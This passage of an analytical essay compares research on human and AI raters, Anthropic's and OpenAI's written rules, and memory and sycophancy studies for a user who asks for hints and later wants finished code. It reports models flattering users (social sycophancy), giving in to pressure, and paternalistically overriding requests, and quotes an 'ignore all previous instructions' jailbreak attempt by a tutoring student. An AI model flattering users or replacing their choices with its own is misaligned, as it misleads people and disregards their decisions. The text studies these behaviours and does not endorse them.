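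These proportions cover only ratings already found to be inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of all ratings reflect no preference. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers report that every inconsistency about generic content was a non-attitude, but they distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences largely by whether the content gives people anything to have a preference about.

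In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. The researchers chose three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent apart from wording. In 17% of 281 comparisons, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person scored a request to override a nuclear reactor's controls as 100 and a similar request as 0. But the second request mentioned maximising the reactor's power output, which a reader might reasonably have taken as a more innocent purpose.

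The less consistent half of raters also scored prompts as less harmful than the more consistent half did, by 13.2 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of them. They treat this as evidence that inconsistency is more than random noise, which would tend to cancel out.

The consistent raters may still have been wrong. Someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the pattern. Condemning a dangerous request is also the respectable answer, and anyone who always gives it will be very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting ratings this way produces a better reward model.

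A rater who steadily repeats an ideal would pass all these consistency tests. Imagine a rater who believes that assistants should make learners think, but who asks for finished code every night at home. When rating answers, this person prefers the hint on Monday and again on Friday, whichever answer comes first and however the developer words the question, and does so for both essays and maths homework.

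Ghafouri and colleagues recognise a closely related problem, which is that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look reliable while measuring something other than what the developer intended. They recommend other methods for such cases, including interviews about how raters understand the criteria. But an interview might not reveal an ideal if the rater sincerely describes it as a preference.

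The paper lists predicting what people actually choose as one sign of a genuine preference. Checking for that sign could reveal when raters' labels reflect their ideals instead, but none of the paper's four consistency tests measures it. Filtering for consistency could even increase the influence of ideals, because a rater with a firm principle will often answer more consistently than one who sees the appeal of both answers. A developer could check this by comparing raters' labels with what they pick when the work is their own. It would be cheaper to ask people separately what they actually want and what they would ideally want, as Khambatta and colleagues did with news articles.

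Ghafouri and colleagues note that developers still depend on human judgements for safety, personalisation and evaluation, though they accept that human ratings may matter less as developers train models on tasks with checkable answers. A test can check whether Maya's code runs, but not whether she should have written it herself. Training from written principles also depends on human judgement, since people have to choose the principles.

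### When an AI plays the rater

Companies can also ask a language model to predict what people would say, which is faster and cheaper than asking them. This could remove the ideals of individual raters, but it may add others. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) compared simulated respondents with real ones. "Silicon sampling" means describing a person to a model, with details such as age, race and political views, and asking how that person would answer a survey.

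The researchers created 5,441 profiles, to match the number of people in their data from the 2020 American National Election Study. They put ten questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. On sensitive questions, the socially desirable option was more common among the simulated answers than among the real ones. On health insurance, for example, the researchers counted higher government spending to help people who can't pay as the desirable answer.

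The real respondents may have given answers that made them look better, so the simulations probably exaggerated a bias that was already there. But on every question that had a socially desirable answer, that answer was also the more left-leaning one, so it is hard to tell which of the two qualities the models favored. All three models are also well behind current ones, which may behave differently.

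Chapala and colleagues suspect that much of the bias comes from training models not to express harmful stereotypes. That training is sensible for an assistant but makes it worse at mimicking the public. Rephrasing the questions more neutrally and in the third person brought two of the three models closer to the real answers, though most of the improvements did not clearly extend beyond these ten questions. Instructions that encouraged sincerity or analytical thinking did not systematically help.

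If a developer used such a model to rate answers for Maya, the model might overestimate how many learners want to struggle with their code. A new assistant trained on those ratings could then serve as a simulated rater and pass the error on. Chapala and colleagues did not test this loop, and their survey questions were about politics rather than AI answers.

### One average for everyone

How much a rater's ideal should count depends on why the company asked for ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters' judgements: extension, evidence and authority. If raters are extending the company's own judgement to more cases, their ideals matter only where the company shares them. If their judgements are evidence about what helps learners, the company should ask whether raters know much about learning. If raters have authority over how an assistant behaves,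 they are more like voters, who may support a library they never visit, so their ideals can count even if they don't live by them.

The paper reports that developers differ widely in how they select raters, instruct them and handle their disagreements, and that they often don't fully explain why. How they handle disagreements matters a great deal for ideals. In the worked example, 38% of raters chose the direct answer, but after training the assistant gives it less than 1% of the time. If developers kept the disagreement in the data, they could at least see that a substantial minority wanted something else.

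Whatever role raters have, the ideals they express in their ratings shape the average reward for everyone without committing any individual to those ideals. A rater who prefers hints to finished code all day at work can go home and ask for finished code, and the assistant will have no record of that preference. Maya, who has never rated anything, may get a hint because strangers thought learners should get one.

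Maya's first message can still make a difference, because a reward model scores an answer in light of the conversation before it. Suppose the training data include conversations in which a user states an aim and later asks for something that contradicts it. If most raters favour answers that hold the user to the aim, the assistant will learn to do the same for anyone in that position. How firmly it holds Maya to her words would then depend on what those raters thought about people like her.

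## What weight do AI companies' written rules give to a user's stated ideals?

A company can decide in writing what its assistant should do when a user's aims conflict, so how firmly the assistant holds Maya to her words doesn't have to depend on raters' opinions. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec both have passages that closely fit Maya's two messages.

### From a written principle to a trained habit

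Bai, Kadavath and colleagues introduced the original method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model first answered prompts that people had designed to draw out harmful replies. The researchers then had it criticise and rewrite each answer using one of 16 written principles, chosen at random. After several rounds, they trained a model on the rewritten answers. The new model produced pairs of answers to further prompts, and an AI judged which answer in each pair better fitted a randomly chosen principle. The researchers trained a reward model on those judgements, much as they would on human ratings.

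A single sentence can have a large effect in such a system. Suppose a developer writes, "Choose the answer that a learner will be grateful for next year", and the AI judge gives the hint a 70% chance of being better than the finished code. The fitted reward is then higher for the hint by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, and the penalty weight is 0.1 as in the earlier example, training makes the hint about 4,800 times as likely as the code. This happens even though the judge's preference was only moderate and the developer hasn't asked any learners what they want.

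Bai and colleagues used AI judgements only to make the model less harmful, and kept human ratings for helpfulness. Whether Maya should get a hint or a function is a question about helpfulness, so in 2022 human raters would still have judged it.

Anthropic now uses its constitution much more widely, and Askell and colleagues call it the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. They generally prefer explaining values and relying on Claude's judgement to setting rules, because training a model on even a narrow rule can change how it sees itself more broadly. For example, if Claude were trained to always recommend professional help when people discuss emotional topics, even when this didn't help anyone, it might come to see itself as caring most about protecting itself from blame. By the same reasoning, a rule that Claude must always hold learners to their goals might lead it to believe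 that it knows better than the people it works for.

OpenAI's Model Spec contains more explicit rules. OpenAI says the document partly describes how its models behave and partly sets a target it can train towards and test against. The company is also exploring new training methods to help models absorb the principles, according to a Reuters story relayed in 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

Like Maya's first message, the documents describe conduct their writers hope to see. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave this way, and *SpecEval* (2025) tests how well 16 models follow the specifications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

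### Reliance that Maya would endorse

Askell and colleagues want Claude to avoid encouraging people to rely on it too much when this isn't in their genuine interest. They consider reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. In their first example, which closely resembles Maya's case, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. But they treat the case differently if the person "has expressed a desire to improve their own abilities".

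Maya has expressed this desire. Stated ideals meet the condition easily, because she only has to express the desire, not act on it. The condition also has no time limit. A sincere aspiration therefore counts as much as a value she already holds, and so would an insincere statement made to impress her manager.

It is less clear what Claude should do differently. It could refuse to write the code, offer a hint first, or write the code and explain each line. Askell and colleagues narrow the choice in their discussion of autonomy, a user's right to make decisions about matters within their own life and purview. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it that way. The equivalent for Maya would be to remind her briefly of her goal and then write the code.

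The bug example is an imperfect comparison because it involves a disagreement between a user and Claude, while Maya disagrees with herself. Her request that the assistant make her work things out was also a decision about her own life, so Claude can't determine which message to follow just by respecting her autonomy.

Askell and colleagues also warn Claude against making too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants, and tell it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Claude can quote Maya's first message back to her without assuming anything, since she wrote it, but it would be assuming a lot to decide that the first message came from the real Maya and the second from a moment of weakness.

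The guidance on wellbeing is harder to apply. Claude should give weight to a person's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic or imposing its own idea of what is good for them. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about what makes someone a good presence in another person's life. People often see enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive, for instance, and see paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. Handing over the code every night could enable an unhealthy pattern, and refusing to hand it over could be paternalistic. Claude's wording probably matters a great deal, because most people would take one offer of a hint as support, but few would want a paragraph about their goals while their program is failing.

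The endorsement test also doesn't specify when the user should reflect. Maya might calmly approve of taking the code tonight because she has a deadline, and still regret it a year from now. *Constructive Alignment* avoids this ambiguity by scoring satisfaction at the end of a course of events, though the assistant may have changed her preferences by then.

One way to make the test more workable is to apply it to Maya's habits, since reliance is a pattern across many requests. Claude can't tell much from one finished function about whether she has come to depend on it. It could give her the code tonight without objection and raise her goal only after she has asked for finished code on most evenings for a month. This would take her first message seriously without turning every request into an argument, but it would work only if Claude could see her requests from earlier evenings.

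### Is a request for hints a request for caution?

Askell and colleagues want Claude to be more careful with instructions that try to unlock non-default behaviour than with instructions to be more conservative. Suppose the operator, the business that built the product, has allowed Claude to swear, and a user's message then includes text that claims to come from the operator and tells Claude not to swear. Claude can't verify the text's source, but it can comply anyway, because it would stop swearing if the user asked.

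Maya's first message is a little like this, because it asks Claude to do less for her. Claude doesn't need to check her identity or motives before giving her hints, so it can easily accept the restriction.

But Claude can drop the restriction just as easily. When Maya writes "just give me the code", she is asking Claude to return to what it would do for almost anyone, and writing ordinary code doesn't need unlocking. The asymmetry would protect her first message only if her second asked for something risky. Askell and colleagues designed it to deal with false claims of authority and potential harm, and using it to protect people's resolutions would be a stretch.

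### OpenAI's rule for conflicting messages

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) addresses more directly which message counts. The October 2025 version gives every instruction a level of authority: root, system, developer, user or guideline, from highest to lowest. Root rules come only from the Spec and can't be overridden. Developers are the customers who build products on OpenAI's models. Guidelines are defaults that a user can override without saying so, for example through context or past behaviour.

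The assistant first gathers every instruction that might be relevant. It then discards any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, any that the writer seems to have given by mistake, and any that a later message at the same level contradicts, overrides or makes irrelevant.

Both of Maya's messages are at the user level, and the later one contradicts her earlier instruction, "Make me work things out myself." That instruction therefore no longer applies, and the assistant should give her the code.

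"I want to become a real programmer" isn't an instruction, and nothing in her second message contradicts it, since plenty of real programmers ask for code. OpenAI also tells the assistant to assume that earlier context is still relevant when this is plausible and it can't tell whether the user has changed the subject, taking into account how much time has passed between messages. After three weeks, a formatting request for one document has probably lapsed, but an ambition to become a programmer probably hasn't. Her ambition therefore still counts as background, even though the instruction attached to it no longer applies.

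A user's stated goal may be lost in a very long chat, however. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may cut a conversation that is too long for the model to process, keeping the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not know which parts the model can still see. Maya could believe that the assistant is ignoring her goal when it no longer has any record of what she said.

If Maya still wants to become a programmer, OpenAI's rules give the assistant some room to act on that goal. OpenAI wants the assistant to consider how to help users achieve their long-term goals, but forbids it to pursue goals in ways that the instructions don't state or logically require. If a user is having trouble with a peer, for instance, the assistant can suggest how to approach the peer but must never message the peer on its own initiative. Maya once said she wanted the assistant to help her become a programmer by making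 her work things out. She has since withdrawn that request, so withholding the code would mean pursuing her goal in a way she no longer authorises.

OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back when a request seems to run against the user's best interests but respects the user's final decision. The assistant could therefore still object, or add a short explanation to the code. OpenAI treats whether to explain code as a choice that a guideline can settle in advance, and a user's history can override a guideline.

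### The ideal that OpenAI assumed everyone has

Users don't have to state an ideal for the rules to give it some weight. In the 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI told the assistant to assume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for "self-actualization, kindness, the pursuit of truth", and the general flourishing of humanity. Self-actualization roughly means developing one's abilities and becoming the person one could be.

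By default, OpenAI attributes an aspirational value to people: an interest in developing their abilities. This may well match what people would say about themselves, since few would tell a survey that they have no such interest, but it may not match how they spend their free time. OpenAI calls the assumption subtle and does not let it override higher-level instructions.

The assumption also applies only to ambiguous instructions, and "Just give me the code" isn't ambiguous. The assumption could matter if Maya pasted in an error message and wrote nothing else. OpenAI supposes that someone who does this is hoping for an explanation, which would already teach her something. If she had also written her first message and not yet contradicted it, the assistant would have a clear instruction to hold back the solution and wouldn't need the assumption.

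### A developer can hold a student to hints

The Spec includes an example in which an assistant does withhold an answer from a learner. A developer has set up the assistant as an algebra tutor for a ninth-grade student and told it to give hints but never the full solution. When the student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve a word problem about a garden's dimensions, OpenAI wants it to keep tutoring. The approved reply offers to work through the problem together and asks how the student might turn the description of the garden into an equation.

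Learners can find this frustrating, but a tutor that gave in to the first such request would be of little use. Oddly, though, these rules give other people's ideals for a learner more force than the learner's own. Maya asked for hints and can cancel them with five words, while the student in the example can't escape hints they never requested.

OpenAI gives developers this latitude partly because it expects those who set overly restrictive rules to lose customers in an open market. That argument is reasonable when an adult is choosing between coding apps, but weaker when a school has chosen the AI tutor for a ninth-grader.

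Claude would probably treat the student the same way. Askell and colleagues let operators stop users from changing Claude's behaviour, and ask Claude to follow an operator's restrictions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. A tutoring company that rules out full solutions has such a reason.

Maya could use the same power on herself, because both documents allow one person to be both the developer and the user. If she built a small app for her own use and put "give me hints only" in the developer's instructions, that instruction would outrank anything she later typed as a user. If she asked for more than hints at midnight, the assistant would have to refuse under OpenAI's chain of command and would have good reason to refuse under Anthropic's constitution. Claude might use its judgement, though, if it could tell that she had written both the instruction and the request.

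She could still delete the rule in the app's settings, but that takes more effort than typing a request, and the extra effort might be enough to stop her on an ordinary evening. Even so, it is strange that the assistant would treat the same person's sentence as a firm rule or a passing wish depending on which box she typed it in.

### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

OpenAI often revises its rules, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list four updates between September 2025 and August 2026, and a much larger revision followed on 29 October. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, lists no further update to the Spec up to 24 November. Under the 2025 version, an assistant was meant to follow the version it had been trained on, so a change of model could change how Maya was treated even if she had said nothing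 new.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models now need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style because style should now depend more on users' preferences.

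Human agency is the value most relevant to Maya's case. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A hint would better help Maya understand the bug and fix the next one alone, but giving her what she asked for would better respect her choice. Human agency therefore supports both answers, and the assistant needs another rule to decide between them.

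The chain of command still provides that rule. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found the chain fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI added a discussion of what to do when a user might reconsider a request. The assistant should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, to consequences they have overlooked, or to a chance to think more carefully. In one of OpenAI's examples, a person realises that a choice that seems harder in the moment "better serves their deeper commitments".

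This could easily describe Maya and her bug. As quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI says that GPT can raise such considerations and help the user reflect, but must not act on a guess about the user's eventual choice as if the user had already chosen. OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants would replace that person's judgement with its own. Askell and colleagues give much the same warning, and also put "really" in quotation marks.

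Maya's case is slightly different, though, because she has already said she'd prefer to work things out, so GPT doesn't have to guess. OpenAI's warning is about a model that invents a wiser user and then obeys the invention. A model that remembers what the user wrote three weeks ago has better evidence. That would justify a more confident reminder, such as "you asked me to push you on these, so do you want a hint first?", but it wouldn't justify refusing to give her the answer.

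OpenAI's new subsection on memory has a similar limit. It covers how conversations and memories should inform GPT's understanding of what people intend and prefer. According to Mowshowitz, GPT should use a person's history to adjust its answers, but shouldn't overgeneralise from it or let it override the details of a request. So a saved ideal can influence how GPT helps Maya, but GPT should still give her what she currently asks for.

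Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version is that in many of its examples, several principles would support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email in the same passage may be one of these. A person about to send it has a lot to lose and can't take it back, so almost any theory of helpfulness would support a pause. But Maya loses very little by taking the code tonight, and she can return to the bug tomorrow. A reminder is harder to justify when the stakes are this low, and it would soon become annoying if she got one every evening.

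### Maya's messages under both sets of rules

The table shows how each document applies to five versions of Maya's case. The OpenAI column combines the 2025 rules for conflicting instructions with the 2026 guidance on reflection.

| Situation | Askell and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Maya asks for finished code once, three weeks after her first message | Claude can mention her goal, then gives her the code | The later instruction wins; GPT can mention her goal first |
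| She has asked for finished code every evening for a month | Her stated wish to improve makes her reliance a concern that Claude should raise | The latest instruction still wins, but GPT has more reason to help her reflect |
| She pastes in an error message and has never cancelled her first message | A hint is the most plausible reading of what she wants | Her first instruction still applies, so she gets a hint |
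| She has never stated a goal and asks for code | Claude gives her the code | GPT gives her the code |
| A tutoring company has ruled out full solutions | Claude gives hints | GPT gives hints |

The two documents lead to nearly the same behaviour on the night in question, though the companies reason differently. OpenAI first asks which instruction is in force, then considers Maya's goal as context. Askell and colleagues start from what would help her, and her goal changes what counts as help. Mowshowitz describes this as a contrast between rules of action and an emphasis on character and virtue.

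The difference is clearest in the second row. Under Anthropic's text, Claude ought to notice that it has been supplying finished code for a month, because a person who wants to improve might not endorse that much reliance. OpenAI's rules deal with each conflict as it comes up, and the most recent request takes precedence on the thirtieth evening just as it did on the first. OpenAI's firmest rule on reliance concerns emotional reliance. According to OpenAI, a root-level section added in October 2025 discourages language or behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally dependent on the assistant. Users could not switch off a rule at that level, but learners had no comparable protection against growing dependent on finished code.

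Neither company treats Maya's stated ideal as binding. Both let it shape an answer when her request doesn't contradict it, and both allow the assistant to remind her of it when her request does. Neither considers whether she ever held that value. An assistant that strictly followed either document would give the same reminder whether Maya was sincere, was deceiving herself, or had filled in a settings page without thinking.

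### Would people use the rules they approve of?

Company employees wrote most of these rules, but both companies have also asked the public what the rules should be. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues had about 1,000 Americans propose rules for an AI and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each. Anthropic then trained a model on a constitution drawn from the statements that won broad agreement. This model showed less bias than one trained on a company-written constitution, on a test covering nine social dimensions, and did about as well at language and maths.

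People voted by agreeing, disagreeing or passing, so they could agree with every admirable statement they saw. The same person could agree that an AI should encourage people to think for themselves and that it should do as it is told. Statements that forced a choice tended to divide people. The researchers left one of these, which put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, out of the public constitution because the groups of voters disagreed about it. Leaving out divisive statements is a sensible way to find common ground, but it removes the ones that would show most clearly what people are willing to give up.

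OpenAI asked for something more concrete in its 2025 consultation, having participants rank four answers to each prompt. It chose prompts for which the ideal behaviour might be a matter of opinion. Three of the answers represented different realistic opinions about how best to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, one of the company's models at the time. Participants reviewed between five and 20 prompts each. They also explained their choices, scored criteria that OpenAI had written in advance, and wrote criteria of their own.

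Ranking complete answers resembles using an assistant more than voting on principles does, because people can see how a principle would work in practice. It is probably also more informative, since people's stated priorities poorly predicted their ratings of particular answers in Chen and colleagues' study. But like other raters, the participants didn't have to live with the consequences of the answers they ranked first.

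Asking people to explain themselves may also have pushed them towards answers that are easy to defend. "It teaches the user something" sounds like a better reason than "I'd be tired by then". OpenAI wanted the explanations so that it could compare people's reasoning with its own principles. That makes more sense for writing rules that people can justify to one another than for finding out what they would use.

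Both consultations therefore mostly measured approval. That may be the right thing to measure for rules about how an assistant treats people other than its user, such as whether it should help someone write a threatening letter. Most of us will never ask for such a letter, but we still have a legitimate interest in the rule. Approval is a poorer guide to rules about how an assistant treats its user, because Maya hasn't agreed to struggle with her code just because a majority thinks learners should.

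Suppose 70% of people approve of a rule that assistants should hold learners to their stated goals, but only 30% would switch it on for themselves. A company that relied on the consultation would adopt the rule for everyone, and 70% of its users would get something they wouldn't have chosen. If the company offered the rule as a setting instead, the 30% could have it without imposing it on anyone else.

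A consultation could find such gaps fairly easily, much as a developer could with raters. Half the participants could rank answers for learners in general, while the other half could bring a task of their own and choose the answer they wanted to work with. It would also help to ask participants what should happen when the same person wants both kinds of answer. Neither consultation included that question in general terms, and OpenAI doesn't credit the public with its current rule on the matter. In its September 2025 release notes, the company attributes several improvements to public input but lists the changes to the chain of command separately, without mentioning the consultation.

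## What do deployed assistants do when a user's request contradicts a stated ideal?

A language model has no record of earlier conversations unless the software around it supplies one. When Maya opens a new chat three weeks after her first message, the software assembles the text the model will read, called its context. Her old sentence can affect the reply only if the context includes some version of it.

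The model receives custom instructions in the user's own words and saved memories as short notes, usually written by the assistant. Some systems store many notes and retrieve only those that resemble the new request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how this can go wrong. A user asks for audio to fall asleep to, the system retrieves a note about liking music with a strong rhythm, and the model recommends fast tracks.

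### What a saved memory looks like

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memories from ChatGPT users who had requested and donated their own data. Only 84 (4%) followed an explicit request to remember something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar share, 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some, but ChatGPT evidently saved most memories without being asked.

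About 52% of the assistant's memories contained something psychological, and 73% of those recorded a desire, so desires appeared in roughly 38% of all the memories. Dash and colleagues define desires as preferences, wishes, aspirations or goals, which covers both a liking for short answers and a hope of becoming a different person. In one example, the user had expressed "a strong desire to make meaningful changes in his life".

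Most of the notes matched what people had typed, but a few turned a request into an ambition. When someone asked for cheap meals that would give them more energy, ChatGPT recorded that he "wants to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet". A note on Maya's message might instead leave out a request, accurately recording that she wants to become a programmer but not that she asked to be made to work things out.

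The memory notes that Dash and colleagues print as examples are plain sentences about the user. A note may include a phrase such as "wants to", but it doesn't show whether the person acts on the wish, still has it, or meant it to take priority over later requests. Custom instructions look more like directions, though people can type hopes there too. The study came out in February 2026, before OpenAI described its new background process for memory, so newer notes may read differently.

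### Do models use what they remember?

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences belonging to 50 invented users. For each preference, they asked the system a direct question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?", and in a separate session gave it a task where the preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic. A system passed the second test if an AI judge decided that its answer took the preference into account better than the same model's answer without memory.

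The assistants recalled users' preferences far more often than they acted on them. When users had stated a preference explicitly, GPT-4o recalled 99% of them but acted on only 38% of those it recalled. Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled 99.5% and acted on 72%. Across both explicit statements and subtler hints, the best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it recalled. Systems were worst at using preferences related to health and therapy.

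Maya's assistant might forget to act on her ambition, but it might also apply it where it doesn't belong. Feng, Gan and colleagues found this second problem using RPEval, a benchmark that pairs a request with a preference the user once stated. The model must choose whether to ignore the preference, let it support the answer, or let it dominate. The table shows how often people and models chose correctly.

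| | Should ignore it | Should let it support the answer | Should let it dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

Most of these models did worse than chance (one in three) at ignoring an irrelevant preference, even though the researchers had told them to consider whether it applied. Feng, Gan and colleagues report that more capable models were worse at this, but the pattern isn't consistent, since the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, had the lowest score of all. *OP-Bench* (2026), which uses 1,700 test cases, also found that models with memory widely overuse it, by bringing up irrelevant details, repeating themselves or agreeing too readily.

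The two results are compatible, because noticing that an allergy matters when planning a picnic is a different skill from noticing that a taste in music doesn't matter when giving advice about sleep. An assistant could overlook Maya's ambition when she pastes in an error message and then mention it when she asks for a pasta recipe. Neither benchmark settles what the assistant should do when she asks for finished code. *Know It, Act on It* counts using a preference as success, and RPEval assumes that each request has one true intention, which is doubtful when a person wants two things.

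### When the model idealises the user

Models can also make a user sound more admirable than the user's own words do. In *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, inferred personality traits such as openness and conscientiousness. It was right 85.69% of the time when it read the answer options to multiple-choice questions, but only 54.50% of the time when it read statements of a user's preferences.

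The model recognised every "high" trait, such as high openness, from the preference statements, but its accuracy on "low" traits ranged from 0 to 40%. If the 200 samples were split evenly between high and low, it averaged 9% on the low ones, and a model that called every trait high would have scored 50% overall.

Zhao and colleagues blame social desirability bias in the model, which they trace to preference-based training. They suggest that the model treats a low score, such as one indicating a preference for routine over novelty, as a criticism and avoids applying it to a user. It applies the same label more readily to an abstract answer option. This is plausible, but a result from one small model can't show that the training was responsible.

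The statements and answer options were synthetic, not real people's self-descriptions and choices, so the result doesn't show that people's choices reveal more about them than their words do. It matters for Maya because it adds a second source of idealisation. She may overstate how much she likes a challenge, but even if she admits that she prefers familiar tools, a model with this bias might still describe her as adventurous.

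### Inferring motives from behaviour

An assistant could instead watch what people do and try to work out why. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, built software that takes screenshots of a person's computer and turns them into factual observations. A model then groups observations that recur or seem to conflict, and proposes a motive for each group. It repeats this with the motives from different days to look for lasting patterns.

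One of its conclusions, which could have been about Maya, described a participant who "aspires to deeply engage with academic material" but relies on AI when short of time. This description includes the ideal, the behavior, and why they differ.

Nine participants rated such conclusions, along with statements from an existing system that mostly reports facts, on a scale from −3 to 3. They found the conclusions much more revealing of who they were (1.17 against −0.37). They rated the conclusions slightly less accurate (1.30 against 1.72), but that difference was not statistically significant. A stronger test would have mixed in conclusions about other participants, because people readily recognise themselves in general descriptions of character.

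The researchers then used the conclusions to guide an AI agent called Dawn, and 12 other people rated the actions it proposed. On a seven-point scale, Dawn's proposals scored 4.60 for addressing people's underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for an agent given information only about the task. Both scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. For someone writing a report, for example, the task-only agent offered an outline, while Dawn offered to split the work into small steps with breaks. The ratings covered only the proposals, and the agent often carried them out poorly.

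The method can also report a problem that doesn't exist. It inferred that one man's cooking with friends was harming his research, which made him wonder whether his life was in disarray. He agreed that the two competed for his time but didn't think this was bad. The student with academic aspirations said several conclusions about her were skewed because the software had observed her only during spring break. If software observed Maya only during a deadline week, it might infer that she had given up on learning.

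### Five days with a personalised adviser

Most of these tests use invented users or last a few days at most, and there is little evidence of how personalisation affects people over time. In one of the larger trials, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a Google model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that kept no information, one that received summaries of earlier conversations, or one that received a profile based on a survey.

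People felt closer to the model and found it more useful as the days passed, but personalisation didn't significantly affect either of these, or their regret about sharing information or about the decisions they had made. After the first session, people with a personalised model were less inclined to take its advice. Memory can't explain this in the group whose personalisation relied on earlier conversations, because there weren't any yet, so the researchers suspect the instructions they had given the model.

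One of the daily topics asked people to draw up a blueprint for a future relationship based on their ideals. In the memory group, the model would have had a summary of that conversation on any later day. The trial could therefore have tested whether the model held people to their blueprints, but this wasn't one of its research questions. Akbulut and colleagues mention reflective endorsement, the idea that people should still approve when they look back, but only as a guide for design. They suggest letting people find and delete personal information they no longer endorse sharing. The same controls would let Maya delete an ambition she had outgrown.

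### Does the assistant flatter the person Maya wants to be?

Researchers call excessive validation of people's feelings, decisions or self-image "social sycophancy" when there is no factual answer to check against. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which leading models validated people's emotions and accepted their view of a problem more than human advisers did.

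Kelley and Riedl tested whether knowing more about a user changes how models give personal advice. They gave nine models 250 requests for advice, with and without a short profile of an invented user, and an AI judge compared each pair of replies. The reply written with the profile was more emotionally validating 66% of the time but more accepting of the user's view of the problem only 27% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The profile made the models both warmer and more willing to challenge the user.

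The pattern changed in debates, where a profile made the models more open to the user's opinion, especially if it suggested that the user liked validation. These profiles described things like age, work and personality, so the results don't show how a model treats a self-image that the user has put forward. The risk for Maya is that the model congratulates her on thinking like a real programmer and then gives her the finished function.

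### How long does a model defend a long-term goal?

The closest published test of Maya's conflict seems to be another part of the same study. Kelley and Riedl built GoalPref-Bench, a set of 250 scenarios in which a user has a long-term goal and an immediate preference that gets in its way. In their multi-round test, the model Qwen3 235B played both the adviser and the user, who pushed back for ten rounds and asked for shortcuts. After each round, a judge decided whether the adviser had sided with the immediate preference.

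The adviser became more likely to give in as the rounds went on. The odds of giving in rose by about 42% per round (an estimated effect of 0.35 in log-odds). At that rate, an adviser with a 5% chance of giving in during the first round would have a 55% chance by the tenth. Giving the adviser a profile of the user made no difference, but when the user argued from personal experience, the odds of giving in were about 4.6 times as high as with generic arguments.

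Some of this may be reasonable. The researchers instructed the simulated user to genuinely want the goal, so in these scenarios it can't be a pose or a passing thought. Ten refusals in a row from a real person would be evidence about what that person wants. Under OpenAI's written rules, an assistant should usually give Maya the code the first time she asks. GoalPref-Bench also states the goal in the adviser's prompt and makes achieving it the adviser's job, while Maya's goal would be one three-week-old note among many.

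### What happens in learning modes?

Students can also ask for help in a mode designed to hold answers back. In *Introducing study mode* (2025), OpenAI promised step-by-step guidance in ChatGPT "instead of quick answers". According to Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025), the mode runs on instructions that OpenAI developed with teachers and other experts.

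*TeachLM* (2025) describes an informal test, over dozens of conversations, of study mode and its counterparts from Anthropic and Google. The testers found that these modes often gave away answers and handled confusion poorly. The models are now more than a year old, and the testers didn't count how often this happened.

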